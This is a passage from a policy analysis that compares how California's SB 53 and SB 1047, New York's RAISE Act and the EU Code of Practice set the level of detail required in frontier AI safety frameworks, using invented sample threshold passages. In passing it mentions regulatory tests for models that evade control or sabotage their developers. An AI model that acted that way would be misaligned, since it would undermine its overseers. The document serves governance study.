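These prohibitions make a short framework more reliable, because a company that writes "outside experts test our models" when none do has broken the law. They don't make the framework longer, and could make it shorter. One participant in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. The commentator tlevin replied that companies can't stay completely silent, because they must publish frameworks and summaries of their assessments. But those documents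 can still be vague. It would be hard to prove passage A false, but easy to catch a company that published passage C and skipped the trial. tlevin accepted that the benefit of the prohibition depends on how much detail companies have to publish.

Developers may also redact what they publish when "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern allows. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years.

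In Passage C, for example, a developer might black out the description of the laboratory task and add, "We have removed this description because it could help someone make the pathogen." Readers would still see the 40% limit and know that something was missing. The developer would find it harder to justify hiding the limit, though it might claim that the figure was a trade secret. The developer initially decides what to redact, and the section doesn't require it to send the full text to the state. But the five-year rule preserves the original in case an investigator later obtains it.

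In July, the trade groups asked the legislature to allow redactions of other "confidential or proprietary information", and in September they objected to having to justify redactions at all. The enacted law includes neither change. It does address part of their argument for general language, because a developer can write a sensitive procedure in full and redact the dangerous part. Readers can see a redaction and question the reason for it, but they can't tell from a vague sentence whether the developer has withheld a detailed procedure or never had one.

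## Laws that say how much detail is enough

A standard of detail is wording that sets how fully a document must describe a topic. California legislators removed the standard from SB 53 before passing it, but three other texts have one: California's vetoed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act as first passed in 2025, and the amended RAISE Act that applies from 2027. These standards measure detail differently, so a framework could meet one and fail another.

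### SB 1047: could an outsider check compliance?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) loosely defined a safety framework, which it called a "safety and security protocol", as a set of documented procedures for managing a model's risks. The protocol had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or sharing the model. The definition didn't mention detail, but a separate list of requirements did. Each protocol had to state its compliance requirements "in an objective manner and with sufficient detail and specificity" for "the developer or a third party" to easily tell whether the developer had followed them.

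This wording ties the amount of detail to a purpose, so an auditor can test whether a framework has enough. The auditor could ask, for each commitment, what evidence would show that the developer had kept it. If the auditor first had to ask the developer what the words meant, the commitment would be too vague. "Readily" suggests that checking shouldn't take a long investigation, and "objective" suggests that the result shouldn't depend on who is judging.

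Passage A, the promise to "consider serious risks", would fail because an auditor who read the minutes of a meeting about biological weapons still couldn't tell whether the developer had considered every "serious" risk. Passage B would fail too. An auditor who saw that 35% of novices had succeeded in the trial couldn't tell whether this was "significant help", and so whether the developer had to apply any safeguards. Passage C would pass because the auditor could check that an outside laboratory tested 100 people, that fewer than 40 succeeded, and that the results appeared within 30 days.

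The test has two weaknesses. A developer could argue from the word "or" in "the developer or a third party" that only its own staff need to understand the protocol, although a protocol that only they understand is hardly an objective statement. The test also accepts commitments that are easy to check but nearly worthless, such as a promise that two employees will sign a form before each release confirming that they considered biological risks.

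Other parts of SB 1047 addressed the second weakness. The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked as planned, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A signed form wouldn't have met that duty, and passage C probably wouldn't have either if its limit were raised from 40% to 90%. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also have considered whether the developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A company would therefore have taken a risk by publishing passage B if its competitors had published passage C.

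The bill also listed six matters that the protocol had to describe "in detail", including the conditions for shutting a model down and how testing accounted for changes made after training. Passage C would have needed more text to meet this requirement, because it doesn't address what happens if someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. The drafters used "in detail" alongside the test of whether outsiders could check compliance, which suggests they didn't think the two meant the same thing.

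From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance with all of these rules every year, including both whether the protocol was specific enough and whether the developer had followed it. The auditor could have recommended improvements, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, possibly one ordering the developer to rewrite a vague protocol.

Supporters of California's SB 1047 emphasised different parts of the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a protocol must have "objective evaluation criteria for determining compliance". *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, emphasised that developers would design the details of their own protocols. The two accounts are compatible, because a developer could largely choose what to promise but had to word the promise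 so that others could check it.

The veto doesn't show that this test was unworkable. In the passage of his veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Governor Newsom agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but objected that the bill didn't rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

### The first RAISE Act: could an outsider repeat the tests?

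An early print of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, used SB 1047's test almost word for word but left out "in an objective manner". It also required a yearly independent audit. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included neither the test nor the audit.

The version that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required detail only for testing. The protocol had to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for assessing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The description also had to cover whether the model could evade control, and whether people could increase the risk by modifying it, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. The early print had required the protocol to "specify" reasonable protections, but the final version only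 required it to "describe" them and didn't mention thresholds.

Passages A and B would fail because neither contains a testing procedure. Passage C describes one, including the number of participants, their training, the kind of task and the success rate without the model. But the developer would still have to explain how it tests for modified models and the other dangers on the list.

Developers also had to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. SB 1047 had contained the same standard.

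Replicating the trial would take much more information than passage C provides. Another laboratory would need to know the exact task, how the developer recruited the 100 people, how long they had, which version of the model they used, whether its refusals were switched on and how the graders defined success. With these details, it could repeat the trial to check whether about 35% of novices still succeeded and whether the developer had made the result look better by giving people too little time.

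The Act required developers to keep these test records but not to publish them, so the public wouldn't have seen them. Developers only had to make the records "as and when reasonably possible". The Act let the Attorney General see a nearly unredacted protocol on request but had no similar provision for test records, although an investigator could presumably have demanded them. New York therefore applied its most exact standard of detail to private files and a looser one to the document that outsiders could read. A replicable test can also be a poor one. Anybody could repeat a ten-question biology quiz, but they would learn little from it about whether a model helps people make weapons.

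### The amended RAISE Act: "in detail" and "handles"

The amended Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ten topics almost verbatim but introduces them differently. California requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the topics, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them.

The change from "approaches" to "handles" is probably the less important one. A company that has never used an outside assessor can describe how it would approach the question, whereas "handles" suggests an account of what it actually does. But "We do not use third parties" still describes how a company handles the matter, and both words leave the choice of method to the developer.

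"In detail" matters more because it concerns the description itself. The table lists three of the minimal answers that might satisfy California's law on the most lenient reading, along with what New York could also expect.

| Topic | Minimal answer in California | What "in detail" might add |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "For each new model, our safety team decides what level of ability would cause concern and tests whether the model has reached it." | Which abilities the team looks for, which tests it uses and how it interprets the results |
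| Third parties | "We consider outside assessment case by case." | What the decision depends on, and what access assessors receive |
| Governance | "Our head of safety makes sure that staff follow this framework." | What the head of safety checks, how often, and what happens after a breach |

The phrase applies only to the framework. As in California, transparency reports need only summarise assessments and their results. A developer might therefore have to describe its biology trial in detail in the framework but could give the outcome in one sentence in the transparency report.

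### What a court or regulator could make of two phrases

Courts usually presume that legislators mean something by every word, especially when they alter text they have otherwise copied. The amendment's history supports that presumption here. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill with California's exact wording, and that legislators then negotiated for measures that went beyond it. If her draft included California's introductory words, somebody must have changed them deliberately. California's legislature had also deleted "in specific detail" from SB 53 only months before New York's amendment appeared with "in detail", so a regulator could argue that New York had chosen to restore what California gave up.

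A developer could point out that New York didn't restore the word "specific", and that its legislators dropped a much clearer test that was in the early print of their bill. One aim of the amendment was also to make the state laws match. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists argued for uniform state laws to give the industry certainty, and that the sponsors secured stronger rules on reporting safety incidents. The developer could argue that if the legislators had also wanted much fuller frameworks than California's, they would have made this clearer.

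Two law firms compared the laws and gave the changed wording no weight. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks". Its summary of the New York requirement includes "handles" but leaves out "in detail". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the framework requirements as "copied from" California's. It warns developers about differences in incident deadlines, fines, ownership disclosures and rulemaking, but not about the level of detail. Neither firm argues that "in detail" is meaningless, so their articles are weak evidence of what a court would decide. They may be better evidence of how developers will behave, since a company that follows such advice could publish the same framework for both states.

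The Act defines sixteen terms but not "in detail", so the phrase has no fixed legal meaning unless a rule from the office that administers the Act now defines it. A developer facing a fine could argue that it had no fair warning of how much detail the state expected. That argument would be strong if its framework had two pages on each topic, but weak if it had only a sentence on each. The most defensible reading is that New York's wording rules out one-sentence answers but doesn't require numbers.

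On that reading, passage A fails and so does passage B as it stands. But a developer could lengthen passage B without making it any easier to check:

"We test each model on two published sets of biology questions. Five biologists then read a sample of its answers and consider their accuracy, their completeness and how easily a novice could find the same information elsewhere. If we conclude that the model gives significant help, we apply appropriate safeguards, which may include refusal training, output filters and identity checks."

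This invented version is detailed, and a New York regulator might well accept it. It would still fail SB 1047's test, because nobody could tell from the biologists' findings whether the developer had to act or which safeguards it had to use. Passage C has the opposite problem. It sets a result that the added safeguards must achieve but describes none of them, so a strict regulator could ask for more detail on mitigations. A requirement to write "in detail" governs how full a description is, which is only loosely related to whether an outsider can check it.

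### What New York gave up and what it gained

New York dropped the yearly audit during the first round of negotiations, along with the test of whether a third party could check compliance. The audit was in the early print of the bill but not in the version that the legislature passed and Hochul signed in December 2025, although Cooley lists it among the requirements that the 2026 amendment removed. The amendment made the changes below.

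| Subject | Act as signed in December 2025 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Ban on deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Protections | The described protections must be capable of appropriately reducing the risk | No standard for how well they must work |
| Topics to describe "in detail" | Testing | All ten topics, including thresholds, third parties and internal use |
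| Test records | Detailed enough for others to replicate the tests | No requirement |
| Changes to the document | Publish the new version after a material change | Publish the new version with a justification, within 30 days |
| Results for each new model | No public report required | Public summary of risk assessments and their results |
| Remedies in the section on violations | Fines and court orders | Lower fines only |

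The amended Act gave the public more information and covered more subjects. Under the original, a developer could have published a thorough account of its testing without mentioning a threshold or an outside assessor. The amended Act also expressly requires developers to comply with their frameworks, whereas the original only required them to "implement" their protocols.

But without the deployment ban, vague wording is more useful to a developer. Suppose a company published passage B and released a model that gave novices dangerous help with a pathogen. Under the first version of the Act, the Attorney General could have sued over the release itself, however the company had worded its protocol. The amended Act has no separate rule against the release, so the case would depend largely on whether the company broke a promise in its framework, misled the public about the risk, or failed to describe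 its safeguards in enough detail.

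## What the EU Code requires a framework to contain

New York's law uses the words "in detail" to set how full a description must be, whereas the EU Code's requirements vary by topic. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must define something measurable or justify its choices on a few topics, but only has to give an outline on others.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the AI Act "relatively vague" on how developers should "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Code describes a process for doing so, but its objectives state that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has met its duties under the Act, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition.

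The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has ten commitments, each divided into measures. Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" framework. Measure 1.1 lists what the framework must contain, Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to carry it out, and Measure 1.3 covers updates. Measure 1.4 requires the signatory to send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

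### The list in Measure 1.1

A framework must contain a "high-level description" of the company's current and planned processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It must also cover seven topics.

| Topic | What the signatory must provide |
|---|---|
| Trigger points for extra evaluations | Description and justification |
| Criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers | Description and justification |
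| Mitigations needed at each tier | High-level description |
| When a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Estimate and justification |
| Outside influence on decisions to proceed | Description of whether there is any and how it works |
| Responsibility for managing risk | Description |
| Updates to the framework | Description |

Trigger points are moments when a developer runs quick, often automated tests, in addition to the full assessment it must complete before a release. They can depend on time, computing power, the stage of training, or who can use the model and with what tools. A developer that tests its model each time training compute doubles must also justify that interval, for example by showing that its earlier models gained few dangerous abilities between doublings.

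For each risk tier, the framework must outline the safety and security mitigations that the developer would need once a model reached that tier. The Code requires the developer to say in advance what these mitigations would be, whereas California's law lets it describe how it chooses them. A list such as "refusal training, output filters and identity checks" would probably satisfy the Code's requirement.

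The Code requires forecasts, which are not among California's ten topics. A developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on estimates it has produced with other companies. A developer could give a range as wide as "between one and five years", but it would also have to set out its assumptions and uncertainties.

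The requirement on outside influence is much easier to satisfy. A signatory must describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model, other than through the results of independent evaluations. "No outside body influences these decisions" would be a complete answer.

The framework has to describe how the company divides responsibility for the four jobs in Commitment 8: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board or a similar body that it is adequate. A sentence such as "Our head of safety makes sure that staff follow this framework" would not be enough.

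The framework must also explain how the company will update it and approve new versions. Measure 1.3 requires every update to have a changelog describing what changed and why, whereas California requires a justification only for material changes.

A signatory must also assess its framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. The signatory carries out the assessment itself. It must check whether it has followed the framework, including any lapses and the reasons for them, and whether the framework's processes suit the risks of its models now and over the next 12 months.

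### How Measure 4.1 defines a usable threshold

Systemic risk tiers are the Code's version of capability thresholds. Measure 4.1 sets three conditions for them:

- The developer must define them in terms of what a model can do, though it may add other metrics such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk.
- They must be measurable.
- At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

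The third condition keeps a framework from going out of date. If a developer has only the 40% limit in passage C and its next model enables 45% of novices to succeed, the developer needs a higher tier, perhaps one set at 70% or one based on how much the model helps trained biologists.

Besides defining tiers, the developer must describe how it will use them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. It must also justify how using them this way "ensures" that the risks are acceptable.

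The Code requires the developer to include an "appropriate" safety margin when it applies its tiers, in case the model becomes more capable after the test, the test did not draw out the model's full abilities, or people get round the safeguards. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin.

The developer could, for example, set a margin by applying passage C's 40% limit to the top of the 95% confidence interval instead of the measured rate. In a trial with 100 novices, it could then release the model without added safeguards only if 30 or fewer succeeded. This margin covers only sampling error, so the developer would need a larger one to allow for weak testing or later improvements to the model.

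Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add mitigations, reassess the risks and, if necessary, restrict the model, withhold it or take it off the market. California's list doesn't require a complete if-then commitment like this. However, the signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Code doesn't set a maximum level.

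### Why four risks must have tiers

If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, a developer can use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four that Appendix 1.4 specifies and every signatory must examine (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation).

The appendix says only that the list takes into account the nature and sources of systemic risks and international approaches to them. It gives no reason for making tiers compulsory, but the rule prevents developers from avoiding measurement where it is difficult. A developer that claims nobody can measure whether a model manipulates voters must still find some measurable ability, such as how far a conversation with the model shifts people's opinions compared with a conversation with a human campaigner.

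The rule is less strict within each of the four risks. Measure 4.1 requires tiers "for each identified systemic risk", and the appendix treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one risk. A developer could therefore argue that a tier covering only biological and chemical weapons is enough. It would still have to justify how that tier keeps the combined risk acceptable, including the risk from nuclear and radiological weapons.

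### Where the Code asks for less

In *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), Lisa Soder and Ema Prović of the think tank interface write that the drafters faced a dilemma because overly specific rules soon become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. They consider the Code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments, partly because developers must define risk thresholds in advance. But they note that it requires "state of the art" safety measures without specifying them.

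Three features of the Code's wording leave room for general language. The first is the phrase "high-level description", which covers both the company's processes as a whole and the mitigations for each tier, and is nearly the opposite of New York's "in detail". A regulator could object to a framework that omitted a process, but would find it hard to object to a short description.

The Code also uses the word "appropriate" to qualify the tiers, the safety margin, the mitigations and the yearly assessment. The glossary partly defines the word by requiring a measure to be "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether the measure follows best practice or goes beyond it. A company therefore can't call a safeguard appropriate merely because it is convenient, but two experts could easily disagree about whether a given filter is suitable.

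The chapter's third recital, an introductory statement that guides interpretation, also makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk. This helps a regulator who wants more detail about a dangerous model, but it also lets a developer write less by claiming that its models pose little risk. The omitted detail may be what a reader would need to check that claim.

The requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework partly makes up for these weaknesses. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company that offered passage B would struggle to call its framework state-of-the-art if most companies had adopted trials like the one in passage C. But if every company wrote something like passage B, the AI Office would have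 to look outside the industry for a better standard.

### Describing and justifying

A justification is harder to write in general terms than a description. "Our safety team tests every model after each stage of training" fully describes a simple process. The Code does not specify how much detail is enough, so anyone who wants more has to argue for it. To justify the process, the developer must explain why tests at those stages would find dangerous abilities in time. Readers can then check whether the explanation is true and whether it supports the developer's choice of process.

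Developers can still write vague justifications, such as "We chose these tiers on expert advice and believe that they keep risks acceptable." But Measure 4.1 requires developers to show *how* the tiers keep risks acceptable, which this example doesn't do. A regulator could reject it for that omission without having to propose a better tier.

The developer that wrote passage C might justify its 40% limit by arguing that making the pathogen takes six steps, each about as hard as the one in the trial. A novice with a 40% chance of success at each step would complete all six about 0.4% of the time (0.4^6), which the developer would consider low enough.

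A critic could reply that a novice without the model, who has a 10% chance at each step, would succeed only once in a million attempts (0.1^6), so the limit would let the model make success about 4,000 times more likely. The critic could also dispute the assumption that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. To complete the argument, the developer would have to estimate how many people might try and state what chance of an attack it would accept. These numbers are invented, but they show how a justification can reveal a weakness that readers couldn't see from the limit alone.

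The duty to justify is also limited, because Measure 3.4 allows a developer to express its risk estimates in words, for example by combining "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The developer could therefore argue that its tiers keep a risk "moderate" and that moderate risks are acceptable. Critics would find this harder to check than a calculation, though it would still give them more to examine than if the developer gave no argument.

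### How METR turned the measures into a template

METR's template for an imaginary developer shows what the requirements look like as a document. METR first wrote it for a draft of the Code in April 2025, revised it in August to match the final text, and revised it again in November. The November version colour-codes passages by source: the numbered list in Measure 1.1 or the AI Act, the requirement for a high-level description, California's SB 53, or no direct source in these.

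| Heading in the template | Related measures | What METR left for the developer to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1.1, 1.2 | Reasons for the trigger points |
| Risk tiers | 1.1, 4.1 | A tier for harmful manipulation, and criteria for any risks beyond the main four |
| Risk acceptance determination | 4.1, 4.2 | Whether and how outsiders influence decisions (with an example) |
| Estimated timelines to higher tiers | 1.1 | Estimates, reasons, assumptions and uncertainties |
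| Risk responsibility | 1.1, 8.1 | Some job titles |
| Updating this framework | 1.1, 1.3 | Nothing |

METR was able to write most of its template's process descriptions for a hypothetical company. The gaps are mainly for numbers, reasons and facts about a particular company, which fits the view that general language works better for describing than for justifying. The template does give general reasons for several tiers, for example that a model could replace the expertise weapon-makers now need. But METR states that it doesn't believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a company that copied it would have to justify a claim that METR doesn't accept.

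METR also had to interpret the Code in several places. For example, it takes the "high-level description" to cover Commitments 2 to 6, which deal with risk assessment and safety and security mitigations. The Code's glossary supports a broader reading, because its definition of mitigations includes governance measures under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. On that reading, a framework would also have to outline how the company reports serious incidents and prepares its Model Reports. The template includes both topics, but METR tells developers that a framework need not discuss Model Reports.

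According to its changelog, METR made the tiers for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research more specific in August to meet the requirement that tiers be "measurable". In November, it added tests to a tier for models that could sabotage their own developer. A model reaches this tier if, for example, it has an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human more than eight hours. Other tests in the same list are much vaguer, such as whether a model has "extreme and/or superhuman capabilities" in a relevant field. METR acknowledges that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier.

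Judging the overall risk was even harder. The August version offered three examples of how to do it, including a limit of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. In November, METR removed this example and one other because they "appeared noncompliant", but didn't explain what made them so. It kept the third, which multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its impact. If specialists who have studied the text closely can change their minds about what complies, companies could reasonably claim to be uncertain too.

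METR also changed its tier for AI research. In August, a model reached the tier by completing machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, with 50% reliability. The November version requires projects of at least 40 hours and raises the required protection against theft of the weights from SL3 to SL4, on a scale designed by the research organisation RAND. Both versions of the tier are measurable, but Measure 4.1 doesn't determine which figure is right, so a regulator who thought 40 hours too lax would have to argue that the tier wasn't "appropriate".

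### How the three passages would fare

| Requirement | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier based on capabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable tier | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Tier not yet reached | No | Unclear | Yes, until a model reaches 40% |
| Outline of mitigations for the tier | No | No | No |
| Reasons why the tier keeps risk acceptable | No | No | No |
| Safety margin | No | No | No |

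Passage A, the promise to "consider serious risks", fails every test.

Passage B, which refers to "significant help" for novices, is a closer case because the glossary doesn't define "measurable", though the better reading is that it fails. A developer could argue that scientists can measure help in a trial, so the tier is measurable even without a figure. But Appendix 1.4 already describes the risk from weapons as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". If similar words were enough for a tier, a developer could copy them from the appendix, and the requirement to make tiers measurable would add almost nothing.

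The longer version of passage B, in which five biologists review the model's answers, would still not define which result counts as "significant help". The developer could fix this by specifying that a model reaches the tier when at least four of the five judge that it would save a novice a month of work. This test relies on opinion, but two people who saw the verdicts would agree on whether the model had reached the tier. The passage's list of safeguards would probably also satisfy the requirement to outline mitigations.

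Passage C has a measurable tier, but to meet the Code it would still need an outline of its safeguards, a justification for the 40% limit and a safety margin. Passage C would satisfy California's requirements on thresholds and mitigations, so the Code is more demanding here.

### The Model Report

Much of the detail a framework can leave out belongs in the Model Report, which a signatory must give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares these reports to system cards, the documents companies often publish with new models.

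| Subject | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General account of processes for all models | Training, abilities, uses and intended behaviour of a particular model (Measure 7.1) |
| Reasons | Justification for tiers, trigger points and forecasts | Detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins (Measure 7.2) |
| Test results | Not required | All results relevant to understanding the risks, with methods and scoring (Measure 7.3) |
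| Examples | Not required | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3) |
| Mitigations | High-level description for each tier | Every mitigation in use; for safety mitigations, also their limitations (Measure 7.3) |
| Outside evaluators | Only the general process for outside influence | Their available reports, or a justification for not using any (Measure 7.4) |

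Suppose a company with passage B in its framework ran the trial in which 35% of novices succeeded. Its Model Report would have to include the result, the task, the scoring method and how the testers drew out the model's abilities, which should show whether the model's refusals were switched off. The company would have to compare the risk with and without its safeguards and provide random samples of the novices' questions and the model's answers. It would also have to explain why the risk was acceptable and what could change that conclusion, such as giving the model access to laboratory software.

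The AI Office would therefore learn far more from the report than from passage B. But a company writes the report after it has seen the results. If passage B were its only commitment, the company could see the 35% figure and then decide that "significant help" begins at 50%. If its framework already set a limit of 30%, the company would have to apply that limit or record in the changelog why it had raised the limit. So a detailed report on each model can't fully replace a specific framework.

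The Code lets small and medium-sized companies include less detail in their reports. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

A signatory must approve its framework internally at least two weeks before releasing the model, and must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The AI Office should therefore have the framework about a week before the release at the latest. The five-day limit also applies to every update.

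The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary. Signatories may remove anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure doesn't require them to mark what they removed. A signatory needn't publish a summary of its framework if all its models qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

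California requires developers to publish the framework itself and to describe and justify any redactions. The August template, which METR based on the Code, had developers promise to publish summaries. The November version, which also takes account of California's law, has them promise to publish the framework.

A company covered by both sets of rules could write one framework and publish it. Or it could send the AI Office a framework with measurable tiers and publish only a brief summary of it, alongside a more general framework for California. Outside biologists then couldn't dispute a 40% limit, because only the AI Office would have seen it.

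## How the EU AI Office can judge a framework inadequate

Each signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted framework, so officials with legal powers can compare passage B ("significant help", "appropriate safeguards") with the Code's requirement that risk tiers be measurable. But the Office enforces the AI Act, and the Code isn't part of it, so to act against a vague framework the Office has to connect the wording to a duty in the Act.

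### Why a vague framework isn't automatically a breach

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't mention a framework or risk tiers.

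Signatories use the Code to show that they fulfil these duties, but commentators disagree about whether signing it creates a presumption that they comply. The law firm UGGC Avocats writes in *AI Act* that signatories should benefit from such a presumption. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes from the Act's text that they don't. Article 55(2) lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, whereas Article 40(1) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has published in its Official Journal. The second reading is more convincing because it also fits the Code's statement that adherence isn't conclusive evidence.

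A framework is therefore evidence that either side can use. Signing the Code isn't a sufficient defence for a company, and the Office would have to show more than that passage B falls short of the Code. The Office would have to argue that the company relies on the Code to show that it controls biological risk, that the Code requires a measurable tier, and that the company has neither such a tier nor any other reliable way to tell when the risk is too high. The company's best reply would be that it tests carefully and adds strong safeguards in practice, despite the gaps in its framework. If that were true, it might well comply with Article 55.

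### What the Office can do

The Commission acts through the AI Office, which has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three as an escalating sequence, backed by fines.

| Article | Power | Could vague wording alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Yes |
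| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | Only if the answers to a request are insufficient |
| 93 | Request measures, up to a recall of the model | Probably not |
| 101 | Impose fines | Probably not, but a misleading answer about the wording could be |

The Office doesn't have to suspect a breach before it requests information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The Office could ask a company whose framework includes passage B which trial result it would count as "significant help", and when it chose that threshold.

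Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or after the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, issues a "qualified alert" about systemic risk. The Office can appoint panel members to run the tests, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. But these tests would show how dangerous the model is, not whether the framework is clear.

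Article 93 is the closest thing to a power to order a rewrite, but its wording doesn't fit that purpose well. In the text adopted in 2024, the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and companies' representatives in the EU, but that provision doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission may also request measures to mitigate a risk, but only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. It may restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, but it would struggle to justify a recall over one vague sentence.

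Christoph describes Article 93 more broadly, as allowing the Office to require a company to "comply with its obligations". If the Commission took that view, it could request a clearer framework directly, and the company could argue in court that the Commission had no power to do so. The Commission might also try to rely on Article 53, which requires technical documentation. But the extra documentation for models with systemic risk, which Measure 10.1 of the Code covers, mainly concerns particular models and their evaluations, so a company could supply all of it without changing passage B.

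An agreement would avoid this problem. Before requesting measures, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. For instance, a company could commit to replacing "significant help" with a limit of 30%, which the Commission could then enforce.

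The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. He gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access. According to Mondaq, however, the full 3% also applies to these failures, and the lower figures come from a different article, on AI systems. Mondaq's account matches Article 101 as adopted.

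Maximum fines are so high that even a small risk of one could make vagueness expensive. In the earlier example, being specific had an expected cost of $5 million because it might delay a release. For Alphabet, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of more than €9 million. But the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the fine. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Commission must also take account of the company's commitments under codes of practice. A fine near the maximum for poor wording is therefore very unlikely.

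### Developers that signed nothing, or only one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code. It still has to comply with Article 55, but it has never promised to have measurable tiers. If Meta published passage B, the Office couldn't rely on a commitment to the Code and would have to show that the company was failing to assess or mitigate risks.

However, Meta also has to show by other means that it complies. According to Christoph, the Commission will trust signatories more under its guidelines, while non-signatories should expect to receive more requests and provide more detailed information. This gives the Office another way to deal with vague language. A non-signatory can leave a threshold out of its framework, but the Office can keep asking how the company decides whether a model is safe to release.

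xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its commitments on frameworks are therefore the same as OpenAI's or Google's. Its refusal to sign the other two chapters affects how it proves compliance on copyright and general documentation.

Because the Code is voluntary, a signatory that disliked the Office's interpretation of "measurable" could prove its compliance another way, as Meta has to. It would then face closer scrutiny, and the Office would have reason to suspect from the timing that the company couldn't defend its tiers.

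### What companies must ask themselves

Under Measure 1.3, signatories periodically assess whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them. Neither assessment works well for passage B. To assess adequacy, a company asks whether its processes suit its models' risks, and it could answer by citing strict internal rules that don't appear in the framework. To assess adherence, it has to list any lapses, but almost nothing would count as a lapse from "appropriate safeguards". By contrast, if a company with passage C skipped its trial, it would have to list that as a lapse.

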